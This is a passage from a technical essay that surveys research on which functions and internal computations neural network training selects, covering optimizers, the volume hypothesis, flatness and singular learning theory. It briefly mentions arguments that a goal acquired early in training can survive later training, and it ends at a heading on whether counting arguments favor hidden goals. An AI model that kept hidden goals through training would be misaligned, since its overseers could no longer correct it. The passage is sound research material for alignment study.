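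Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low and high. Color was an easy but unreliable clue. In another version, a small watermark was highly predictive, but using it required learning many separate patterns. To estimate a feature's description length, they trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on the examples that came next. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore has a short description.

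With more data, networks switched from relying on color to digit shape, or from digit shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only predictors that each use one kind of feature, but the networks switched gradually. The watermark result also shows that more data can make a network less reliable, since watermarks may mean something different in new settings.

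This evidence fits the order-of-learning view but does not favor it over the volume-based view, because in singular learning theory, too, more data lets a small advantage in loss outweigh a fixed penalty for complexity. The description lengths also come from training networks of the same general kind. The result therefore shows that the ease of learning each feature separately predicts which one a network will use when it has both. It does not establish that networks prefer features that are simple by some independent standard.

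### Optimizers that change the order

Gradient descent favors strong patterns because they produce larger slopes. Adam and Muon rescale those slopes, and this can reduce or remove the advantage.

Vasudeva and colleagues studied data with one class in a single cluster and the other in two, so that the best boundary is bent. They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary using one input, while sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, learns a bent boundary using two. Under sign descent, an input with a small but consistent slope counts as much as one with a large slope. The proofs assume unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer, but experiments with ordinary losses and the full Adam optimizer agreed:

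| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a misleading colored patch, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit-and-photograph images, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Artificial yes-or-no features, accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam reduces the reliance on easy features without removing it, since 14.2% is still far worse than guessing.

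In the two-layer linear model, idealized Muon reverses the order in which gradient descent learns the patterns and removes the plateaus. It makes both weights grow at a constant speed, whatever the strength of the pattern, so u grows roughly like t² until it reaches s. We calculate that, from the same start of 0.001, the network half learns the weak pattern at time 0.68 and the strong one at 1.38. These times are not comparable with those for gradient descent, because the step sizes mean different things.

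Learning everything at once can help with rare cases. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025), networks learned to recognize digits whose color matched the label 99% of the time. On the digits with the wrong color, networks trained with Muon improved much sooner than those trained with momentum versions of gradient descent and sign descent. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a similar advantage for Muon over Adam on rare classes in text.

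Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that which optimizer better resists a misleading feature depends on the data. They brightened a single pixel in images of digits, at a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the shape of the digit for longer, while Muon began using the pixel early. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better than SGD. Gradient descent therefore does not always learn the misleading feature first.

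The other experiments used tasks with a shared rule. In one, a linear network had seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items, and trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD learned a common internal code of rank 4 and got the other 35 combinations right. Idealized Muon also fitted the training data perfectly, but it memorized the 14 combinations separately and failed on the rest. In another task, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Those trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the trained step of 2, while those trained with Muon handled it poorly.

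As with the diagonal networks, the mapping from weights to functions cannot by itself explain the difference in the first task. But these models are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large ones stably with SGD. It is unclear how much of this difference remains at the scale of DeepSeek-V4, which its developers trained with Muon.

### Starting from a pretrained network

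Pretraining can change the order of learning even if the later training data stay the same. Suppose pretraining has raised the weak pattern in the linear model to 0.2, while the strong one is at 0.001. Gradient descent then has half learned the weak pattern by time ½ ln 4 = 0.69, before the strong one at 1.04. If either pattern is enough for the new task, the network may rely on the weak one, even though a randomly initialized network would have learned the strong one first.

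The compression account gives the same prediction. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complex feature, so it takes fewer examples to justify using it. If pretraining had supplied 1,500 of the 2,000 extra bits in the earlier example, the switch would come at 5,000 examples instead of 20,000.

Volume under the original initialization distribution is also a weaker guide to which solution fine-tuning selects, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than a random draw from that distribution. A short run with small steps reaches only solutions near its starting point, and developers usually train language models in several stages, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Some arguments about hidden goals rely on this influence of the starting point, because they assume that a goal acquired early can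 survive later training. It is less certain how strongly the path matters in large models, since Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found that the larger language models they compared grew more alike late in pre-training despite having different seeds.

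## Whether gradient descent differs from drawing a fitting network at random

Guess and check draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. It has no optimizer and no order of learning, so only the architecture and the distribution of those weights can influence which fitting function it selects. If the parameter-function map also mostly determines which function ordinary training selects, guess and check should produce networks that do about as well on new data as those from gradient descent. If the optimizer's geometry or the order of learning matters more, the randomly drawn networks should do clearly worse, and changes that affect only gradient descent should widen or narrow the gap.

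Researchers call the first prediction the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose trace it to Chiang and colleagues (2022), who proposed that solutions that generalize well fill more of weight space than solutions that don't. The hypothesis claims that most weight settings that fit the data generalize well, and that gradient descent finds good networks for this reason. The first claim can be true even if gradient descent finds good networks for some other reason.

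Testing either claim directly takes a lot of computation. If a random network gets each yes-or-no label right half the time, fitting 32 labels takes about 4 billion draws on average. With ten classes and a one-in-ten chance per label, fitting 600 labels would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ draws. Real labels take fewer draws than this because random networks are biased toward simple functions, but the number still rises steeply with each added example.

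### Comparing the probabilities of individual functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this much computation by approximating guess and check. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once it made no training errors, and recorded how the network labeled 100 new images. They treated each set of 100 labels as one function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which approximates what guess and check would return for a very wide network.

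The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The match was somewhat looser in most of the other tests, which included Adam, convolutional networks on images of clothing, and a recurrent network on film reviews.

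A function's volume depends on how many weight settings compute it, while its probability under SGD depends on how many starting points lead to it, so it isn't obvious why the two should agree. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, SGD is also much more likely to reach a function with a large volume. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, which weakens the bias, the two methods no longer matched. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the random draws, and only 24.3% of the SGD runs reached a function that the random draws also found.

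Errors on different images were almost independent, so the two methods mostly agree about which images are hard. This is a less detailed agreement than a match between whole functions might suggest. Training settings also affected the error. With Adam, it was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. That difference is small compared with the 50% error of random guessing, but the larger batches led to more than twice as many mistakes.

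### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on small image tasks and reported that its networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the similarity depended on SGD's starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change which class these networks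 predict.

Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large scores, which leave almost no gradient once the network classifies the examples correctly. SGD then almost stops changing the weights, even if the decision boundary is still close to the training examples.

Peleg and Hein also questioned how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Larger weights lower the loss without changing any decision, so the outputs have to be rescaled before losses are compared. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' norms, and found that guess and check improved with width among networks with equal rescaled loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, guess and check got worse with width. They therefore relied mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

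When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one epoch, its rescaled losses were comparable to those of guess and check, and it still did better at equal rescaled loss. This suggests that the loss function alone doesn't explain SGD's advantage, even though SGD goes on to increase the margin while guess and check accepts any network with no training errors. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, although these networks already fitted the data.

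Further experiments used up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. Wider networks did better under SGD but about the same under guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Extra layers made guess and check worse and did not help SGD, which they attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

### Width and depth in matrix factorization

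In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied guess and check on matrix factorization problems with a low-rank target. The method draws the factors at random until the error on the measurements falls below a fixed threshold. They proved that as the factors get wider, the method's chance of getting the rest of the matrix right falls to that of a single random draw that ignores the data.

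A 2 × 2 example shows why. Suppose the true matrix has rank 1 and the known entries are w₁₂ = w₂₁ = w₂₂ = 1, so the missing entry w₁₁ must also be 1. If the two factors have width 1, every product has rank 1, and the known entries determine the missing one. With width k, each entry is a sum of k random terms. By the central limit theorem, the four entries approach independent draws from a bell curve as k grows, so in the limit the three known entries give no information about the missing one.

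Gradient descent does not have this problem. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem that gradient descent on a two-layer linear factorization recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows, provided the starting weights are tiny and the measurements are suitable.

Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. If each of ten factors stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the rest, their product would stretch it about 58 times as much. Deep random products are therefore close to rank 1 once rescaled to a fixed size. If the true matrix also has rank 1, nearly every draw that fits suitable measurements is close to it, and the probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements showed both trends.

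The width theorem covers linear and tanh networks but not ReLU networks. It also holds the threshold fixed as the width grows, so it leaves open whether a stricter threshold would keep guess and check from failing. The depth theorem covers only linear networks and rank-1 targets. Unlike the width theorem, it rescales each random draw.

Depth helped guess and check here but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments. This is probably because products of many random matrices tend to be the kind of matrix that Alexander and colleagues chose as the target, and nothing guarantees a similar match for images.

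### Counting networks by their accuracy

The Wang-Landau method, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, makes it feasible to study larger datasets. It can estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, g usually peaks sharply at some value of Q, so guess and check would almost always return a network with test accuracy near that value.

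The method starts with g = 1 everywhere and takes a random walk through weight space:

1. Change a few weights at random and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current accuracies by a factor f, initially about 2.718, and record the visit.
4. Once the visits are spread almost evenly over all accuracies, replace f with its square root, clear the record and continue until f is very close to 1.

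Suppose that, among networks that fit the training data, 1,000 times as many score 70% on the test as score 90%. Random changes lead to the larger group far more often. Once the estimates are right, though, the walk accepts a move from the smaller group to the larger one only once in 1,000 tries, so it spends equal time in each. If it spends too long in one group, step 3 raises that group's estimate and makes further visits less likely. The result gives only the ratios between group sizes, but these are enough to locate the peak.

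Early results supported the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the method to small networks that classified points on a spiral. Among the networks that fitted the training data, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version for continuous weights to four kinds of task. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better on new data than those trained with SGD.

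This supports the claim that most networks that fit the data generalize well. But it counts against the claim that SGD resembles a random draw, since SGD generally did worse. The advantage of high-volume networks is even larger on tasks with grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests that this may be because gradient-based optimizers lower the loss so quickly that they trap the network in a solution that does not generalize.

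### How the gap changes with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 30, 300 or 600 training examples in ten classes. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks was finite. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and about 76,000 weights. The largest calculation took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per random walk.

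On MNIST with the base network, random draws scored 28.5% and gradient descent 58.7% with 30 examples. The scores were 66.6% and 83.2% with 300 examples, and 75.0% and 88.5% with 600. The table gives the advantage of gradient training in percentage points for all the networks:

| Dataset and network | Full batch, at 30 / 300 / 600 examples | Small batches, at 30 / 300 / 600 examples |
|---|---|---|
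| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Gradient training did better in every comparison, and its advantage always shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600 it grew in four of the twelve cases, though by less than the typical variation between training runs. The peak of g also became sharper with more data, so the networks that fit the training data became more alike in test accuracy.

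Measuring the gap in percentage points may exaggerate the convergence, because the gap has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST with 30 examples, random draws from the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 examples they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

In the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, random draws did not overtake gradient training even with 600 examples, whereas the most common networks generally did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Network size may matter as well as the amount of data. In the 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that high-volume networks have a larger advantage when they are narrower, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. The base network of Pakman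 and colleagues had more than 100 weights per training image even with 600 examples.

Gradient descent is not necessary for generalization, since randomly drawn networks that fit 600 MNIST images reach 75% accuracy, where guessing would reach 10%. But it often improves accuracy a great deal, especially when examples are few and the network is large. Mingard and colleagues found a near tie with 10,000 images, which suggests that the gap can almost close, at least for wide networks on an easy task. Nobody has made this comparison for a large language model, and binary networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights are a weak basis for guessing the result.

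### Equal accuracy, different networks

Gradient descent and random drawing could reach the same accuracy but still select networks that differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares two small transformers that add numbers modulo 67, one trained with AdamW and the other found by Wang-Landau sampling. Both have the same weight norm and answer every test question correctly.

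Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random labels. By the time the networks had memorized the new examples, accuracy on the original test had fallen to about 75% for the AdamW network but only to about 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples followed an addition rule modulo 37 instead, accuracy on the original test was about 97% for the AdamW network and about 100% for the sampled one.

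The weights also differed. In the matrix that computes the attention queries, the effective rank was 2.2 for the AdamW network and 96.8 for the sampled one, out of a possible 128. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sampled network spreads its knowledge over more directions, which protects it when the weights change. Weight decay may explain part of the difference in rank, because it shrinks weights that do not help lower the loss, while sampling leaves them at random values. The study compared only one network of each type, and their training losses differed (about 0.14 for AdamW and 0.37 for the sampled network), so it can't establish that the selection method caused the difference in forgetting.

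The other experiments measured only how networks performed on ordinary test data. Even the function-by-function comparison by Mingard and colleagues used 100 test images from the same source as the training data. If a network behaved differently on one input in 10,000, 100 test images would include such an input only about 1% of the time. Gradient descent and random drawing could therefore match closely on this test and still differ in how often they select networks with rare but important behaviors.

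## Whether training's bias settles how a function is computed inside

Most theorems about implicit bias identify only a function or a margin, so they do not distinguish between networks that compute the same function by different steps. But training can favor one way of computing a function over another. In the coin model, SGD drifted toward weights of equal size while the predicted probability stayed the same. The same kind of drift occurs in larger networks, where it can favor surprisingly complicated solutions.

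### Learning to copy the input

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a network that only has to output its input. Each layer adds a trained linear function of its input to the input itself, so two layers compute

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x,

where the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The training labels are the inputs plus random noise, so the best prediction is the input itself. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero achieves this, but so does any pair in which the second layer reverses what the first one does.

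If the inputs are single numbers, each layer multiplies by a number, w₁ or w₂. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 copies the input and has the same expected loss. SGD still moves along this curve until it is close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

We can explain the drift by comparing one step of gradient descent with gradient flow over the same time η. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the current weights w, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent ends at w − ηg. The gradient changes along the path of gradient flow, so the flow ends at w − ηg + ½η²Hg, apart from smaller terms. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss moves the flow's endpoint by −½η²Hg, which cancels the extra term. To this order, gradient descent on L behaves like gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

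SGD needs the same correction for each batch. Averaged over batches of B examples, the added term is

(η/4)(‖∇L‖² + V/B),

where V is the variance of the gradient from a single example. At a minimum ∇L is zero, but V usually isn't, because noisy labels keep producing gradients in random directions. All minima have the same L, so only the term ηV/(4B) distinguishes between them.

In the one-number case, with inputs and noise of variance 1, the error on each example at a minimum is just the label noise ε. The slopes are −2εw₂x and −2εw₁x, and their average squared size is

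V = 4(w₁² + w₂²) = 4(w₁² + 1/w₁²).

This is 17 at (2, 0.5) and reaches its minimum, 8, at (1, 1). The drift is slow because, as in the coin model, each update shrinks w₁² − w₂² by only a small fraction. With a step size of 0.01 and one example at a time, we calculate that this difference halves about every 1,700 steps.

With vectors, the result depends on how the label noise varies between directions. Suppose the noise in some direction has variance λ, and the first layer stretches that direction by a factor s. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, that direction contributes s² + λ/s² to the extra term, up to a constant. This sum is smallest when s is the fourth root of λ. If one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches it twice as much, and the second layer undoes the stretching. If the noise is equal in all directions, the first layer only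 rotates or reflects the input.

Experiments with 16-dimensional inputs closely matched this rule. Weight decay pulled the stretches toward 1, but when the noise is uneven, no finite amount brings them to exactly 1. SGD therefore does not generally find the zero-weight solution, even with a penalty that favors it.

Factoring each weight matrix reverses the outcome. Arditi and colleagues replaced W₁ with a product A₁B₁ and W₂ with A₂B₂, which doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so every example's gradient is zero when all the factors are zero. This minimizes the extra term, and SGD drives the weights to zero without weight decay. The same happened in networks with ReLU units. With equal noise in all directions, the trained parts of the two layers contributed 0.87 times the size of the input in the direct version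 and 0.003 times in the factored one.

The theory does not always predict what SGD does. When the inputs and the label noise each varied more in some directions than in others, and those directions did not line up, the trained weights differed noticeably from the prediction. Reducing the step size did not remove the difference. The experiments also used only plain SGD on fresh data, without momentum or Adam.

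### Flat minima

Many researchers have attributed SGD's success to a preference for flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) trace this idea to work from 1997 and 2017 that linked flatness to good generalization. One reason to expect this preference is that gradient descent cannot settle at a very sharp minimum. With learning rate η, each step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the displacement grows when h is greater than 2/η.

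In the one-number copying problem, flatness, gradient noise and sensitivity to changes in the weights all depend on w₁² + w₂²:

| Multipliers (w₁, w₂) | Average squared gradient | Largest curvature | Extra loss from random weight changes of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 0.020 |
| (2, 0.5) | 17 | 8.5 | 0.043 |
| (10, 0.1) | 400 | 200 | 1.00 |

With a step size of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent could settle at either of the first two solutions but not at the third, where the curvature is far above 2/0.1 = 20.

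The table also illustrates a standard objection to explaining generalization by flatness. All three networks compute the same function and so generalize equally well, yet the curvature in the last row is 50 times that in the first. The same can happen in ReLU networks, where multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature but not the output. The flatness of one weight setting therefore cannot explain why its function generalizes. A defender of the flatness explanation could instead compare functions by the flattest weights that compute each one. But because flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function, a preference for flat weights can influence which internal computation training selects.

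For SGD, stability also depends on whether the examples share directions of curvature, which Chang and Khanna measure with a quantity they call coherence. In a two-layer ReLU network that memorizes each of 100 examples in a separate unit, changing one unit affects only one example, and the coherence is about 1. If all the examples depend equally on the same direction in weight space, the coherence is 100. Their bound guarantees that SGD will leave a minimum when the step size exceeds a threshold, which is proportional to the coherence at equal overall curvature. Shared features therefore make a solution more stable. Adding random noise to the weights speeds up the escape from unstable minima without changing which ones are unstable. Sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, makes the stability condition stricter, although the proof uses a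 simplified version of the method's update rule.

When label noise is uneven, SGD can select a solution that is not the flattest. Arditi and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which this happens, and their fourth-root rule implies the same. In the two-dimensional copying problem, flatness is a good guide to what SGD selects only when the noise is even. With a 16-to-1 noise ratio, we calculate that the selected weights have a total curvature about 34% above the minimum.

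### Hidden representations in linear networks

An input's hidden representation is the list of the hidden units' values for that input. In a two-layer linear network, any invertible change to these representations, not just a rotation, leaves the output the same if the second layer undoes it. For a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found optimal weights that make the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. This network performs the task perfectly, but the hierarchy cannot be inferred from its hidden representations.

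Braun and colleagues compared networks using a table of similarities, which lists the inner product of the hidden representations for each pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden layer does not change this table. They then asked which further requirements would determine it.

Good performance on new data does not determine how a network computes its function internally, because it depends only on the function itself. Robustness to input noise doesn't either. In a two-layer linear network, this noise adds an expected loss proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product of the two matrices, not on the individual matrices.

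Robustness to noise in the weights does determine the table of similarities. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected loss rises with the sum of ‖W₁X‖² and ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs. The first term measures the size of the hidden representations and the second the size of the output weights. All solutions that minimize this sum have the same table, which in the hierarchy task reflects how close the items are in the hierarchy. Minimizing the total squared norm of the weights also fixes the table, though usually to somewhat different values.

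Weight decay and gradient noise could therefore remove much of the freedom, but neither fixes the rotation of the hidden layer, which matters for interpreting individual units. Gradient noise can also favor different solutions than uniform noise in the weights does. In the copying problem, uniform weight noise favors equal stretches in all directions, while SGD selects unequal ones if the label noise is uneven.

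Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function in different ways. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They also rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with no effect on the output, all of which preserve the function exactly. The altered networks had the same test error as the originals, but their error rose faster when noise was added to the weights.

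### Modular addition

Researchers have worked out the algorithm that some networks use for modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), which gives a clearer view of what training selects. Levine describes a small transformer that learned to add modulo p. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, then combines sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum.

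On a 12-hour clock with frequency k = 1, the number 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The angles add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the angle for 2. With k = 5, the same numbers become 270° and 30°, and their sum is 300°, which is the angle for 2 at that frequency. Both frequencies give the right answer, but networks that use different frequencies have different weights and activations.

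For addition modulo p, a network can score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where k is a frequency. The score is largest when c is correct. When p is 97, the correct answer scores 1, but two wrong answers score 0.998. Using several frequencies separates the correct answer from the others better, because different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency. There are 48 usable frequencies, since k and −k are equivalent, so a network that used five of them could use any of about 1.7 million sets.

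Levine reports that the frequencies differ between random seeds. This may be because of a symmetry: for a prime p, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant changes the frequencies but keeps every sum correct. If the training data include all sums and the network starts with random weights for each number, neither the data nor the architecture favors one frequency over another, so the starting weights must determine which frequencies the network uses. Knowing that training will produce this kind of algorithm is therefore not enough to predict the weights.

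For more general multiplication tables, the counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, which are basic ways of expressing a group's elements as matrices. These can differ in size, so the symmetry argument does not make them all equally likely. Levine lists as an open problem how a network's width and the strength of weight decay affect the probability that it learns each representation.

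A network can also fit the training sums by memorizing them. One explanation of grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing, is that the network contains two circuits, or groups of weights that carry out a computation. One circuit memorizes the examples, and the other applies the general rule. The network learns the memorizing circuit faster, so that circuit produces the early fit. But it needs more weight for every additional example, while the general circuit handles all of them with the same weights.

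Weight decay keeps shrinking both circuits, and the log loss keeps pushing the scores back up. The circuit that produces high scores with the smaller norm gradually takes over. Suppose memorizing one example takes 1 unit of squared norm, and the general circuit takes 1,000 units to produce equally high scores on all examples. Weight decay would then favor memorization if there were fewer than 1,000 examples and the general circuit if there were more. This explanation resembles the compression account of Marty and colleagues, with norm in place of description length.

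The account explains a choice between two functions, since the memorizing circuit fails on new sums. It does not predict which frequencies the general circuit will use if they all need the same norm. Networks with the same norm can also differ in larger ways. The AdamW-trained and randomly sampled networks for addition modulo 67 had the same norm but very different effective ranks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

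*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same image but have very different origins. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its color, so one image shows its output for every possible input. The activity of each hidden unit also forms an image, which makes the whole computation visible.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. The site changed both the weights and the connections of the networks that generated the images, without a fixed target. One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers, then used SGD to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull's pixels.

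The two images look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units represent features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD-trained network, the hidden units form a patchwork, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a single weight distorts the image.

Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what one could, such as the symmetry of the two sides, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. They checked whether a different choice of axes would reveal order in the SGD-trained network, and found none. Two other Picbreeder images and standard ReLU networks gave similar results.

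This shows that SGD can fit a function perfectly without finding its most orderly implementation. It doesn't show that SGD was the cause, because the bred network also differed in being shaped by human choices and growing gradually. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and limit their claim to conventional SGD with a single fixed target. The image also has no label noise, so once a network reproduces every pixel exactly, each pixel's gradient is zero and the drift that Arditi and colleagues studied would stop.

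The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. This is consistent with separate mechanisms for counting different things, but behavior alone cannot establish that the mechanisms are separate. Kumar and colleagues add that such errors may disappear in larger models even if the fractured mechanisms remain.

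Further training can reveal differences between networks that their outputs do not. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) alternately trained networks on changed and original versions of one part of their task, and tested whether they still performed the rest correctly. In one experiment the function was |x|, and this training used only positive inputs. Hand-built networks in which changing one weight would change the slope on both sides of zero forgot the negative side much less than networks trained from scratch. Bred image networks had a similar advantage over SGD-trained copies.

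The advantage depends on the new task. A hand-built network can lose its symmetry if the new data are asymmetric or if the new slope is too far from the old one. The same data may also have more than one orderly representation. Between −1 and 1, for example, |x| matches part of a repeating triangle wave, and a network built around the wave would change differently under further training.

### Programs as points in weight space

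Bayesian theory gives a different reason to expect a preference among implementations. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study this preference for Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. They replace each table entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. This makes ordinary programs points in a continuous space, where one can measure how quickly the loss rises around each program.

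A program lies in a flat region if its output rarely changes when there is a small chance of misreading its rules. Murfet and Troiani prove that the curvature depends on which single errors flip the output, and on whether errors in different entries do so on the same inputs. Such errors can affect two programs for the same function differently, so the programs can have different local learning coefficients. The Bayesian posterior can then favor one over the other, even though both make the same predictions.

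Their main example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They ran it for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters and considered 30 ways of changing an entry in its table. 24 of these changes never affect the output on their own. The other six can partly compensate for one another, and the loss curves in only 4 of the 30 directions.

Tolerating errors lowers a program's learning coefficient. If we allow only the 24 harmless kinds of change, the coefficient is at most 6, compared with 12 for an ordinary model with 24 independent weights and a single best setting. This kind of simplicity depends on how a program runs, which its length alone does not capture.

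The preference also depends on the machine that runs the program, much as description length depends on the language used. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the result instead of executing the steps, so the structure of that part has no effect on the geometry. They do not think a program has a single natural geometry.

### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian preference?

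In the copying problem, SGD and the Bayesian posterior disagree. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has a learning coefficient of 1/2, so the main term in the Bayesian formula favors none of them. With a flat prior, we calculate that a stretch of the curve near (1, 1) holds about 1.5 times as much posterior probability as an equally long stretch near (2, 0.5), and more data does not increase this ratio. SGD with small steps, by contrast, ends up close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If we factor the weights, the coefficient is still 1/2 at every solution, including the zero-weight solution that SGD collapses to.

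For neural networks in general, the question is still open. Levine suggests starting with deep linear networks, where both sides are easier to calculate. The local learning coefficient is defined only at minima, so the first task is to find a replacement that works at the saddle points near which training slows between learning one pattern and the next. One candidate measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights shrinks as we require their loss to be closer to the saddle's, whether above or below it. The conjecture is that this number rises with each new pattern the network learns, while the loss falls.

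Another of Levine's problems concerns modular addition. A one-layer network that squares the sum of two table entries has exact solutions in which each active unit uses a single frequency. Nobody has shown whether every exact solution near one of these with the lowest learning coefficient has this form. A proof would connect the Bayesian kind of simplicity with an algorithm that people can read from the weights, while a counterexample would show that the two do not always occur together. The smallest interesting case is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

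Levine also proposes a one-dimensional version of the video game in which the target is usually at the right-hand end. The question is how often a two-layer network trained to imitate optimal play will move right when the target is on the left. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the input encodes the target's position, not on the starting weights. For nonlinear networks of finite width, the probability is unknown even with two hidden units.

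## The argument that counting and simplicity favor hidden goals

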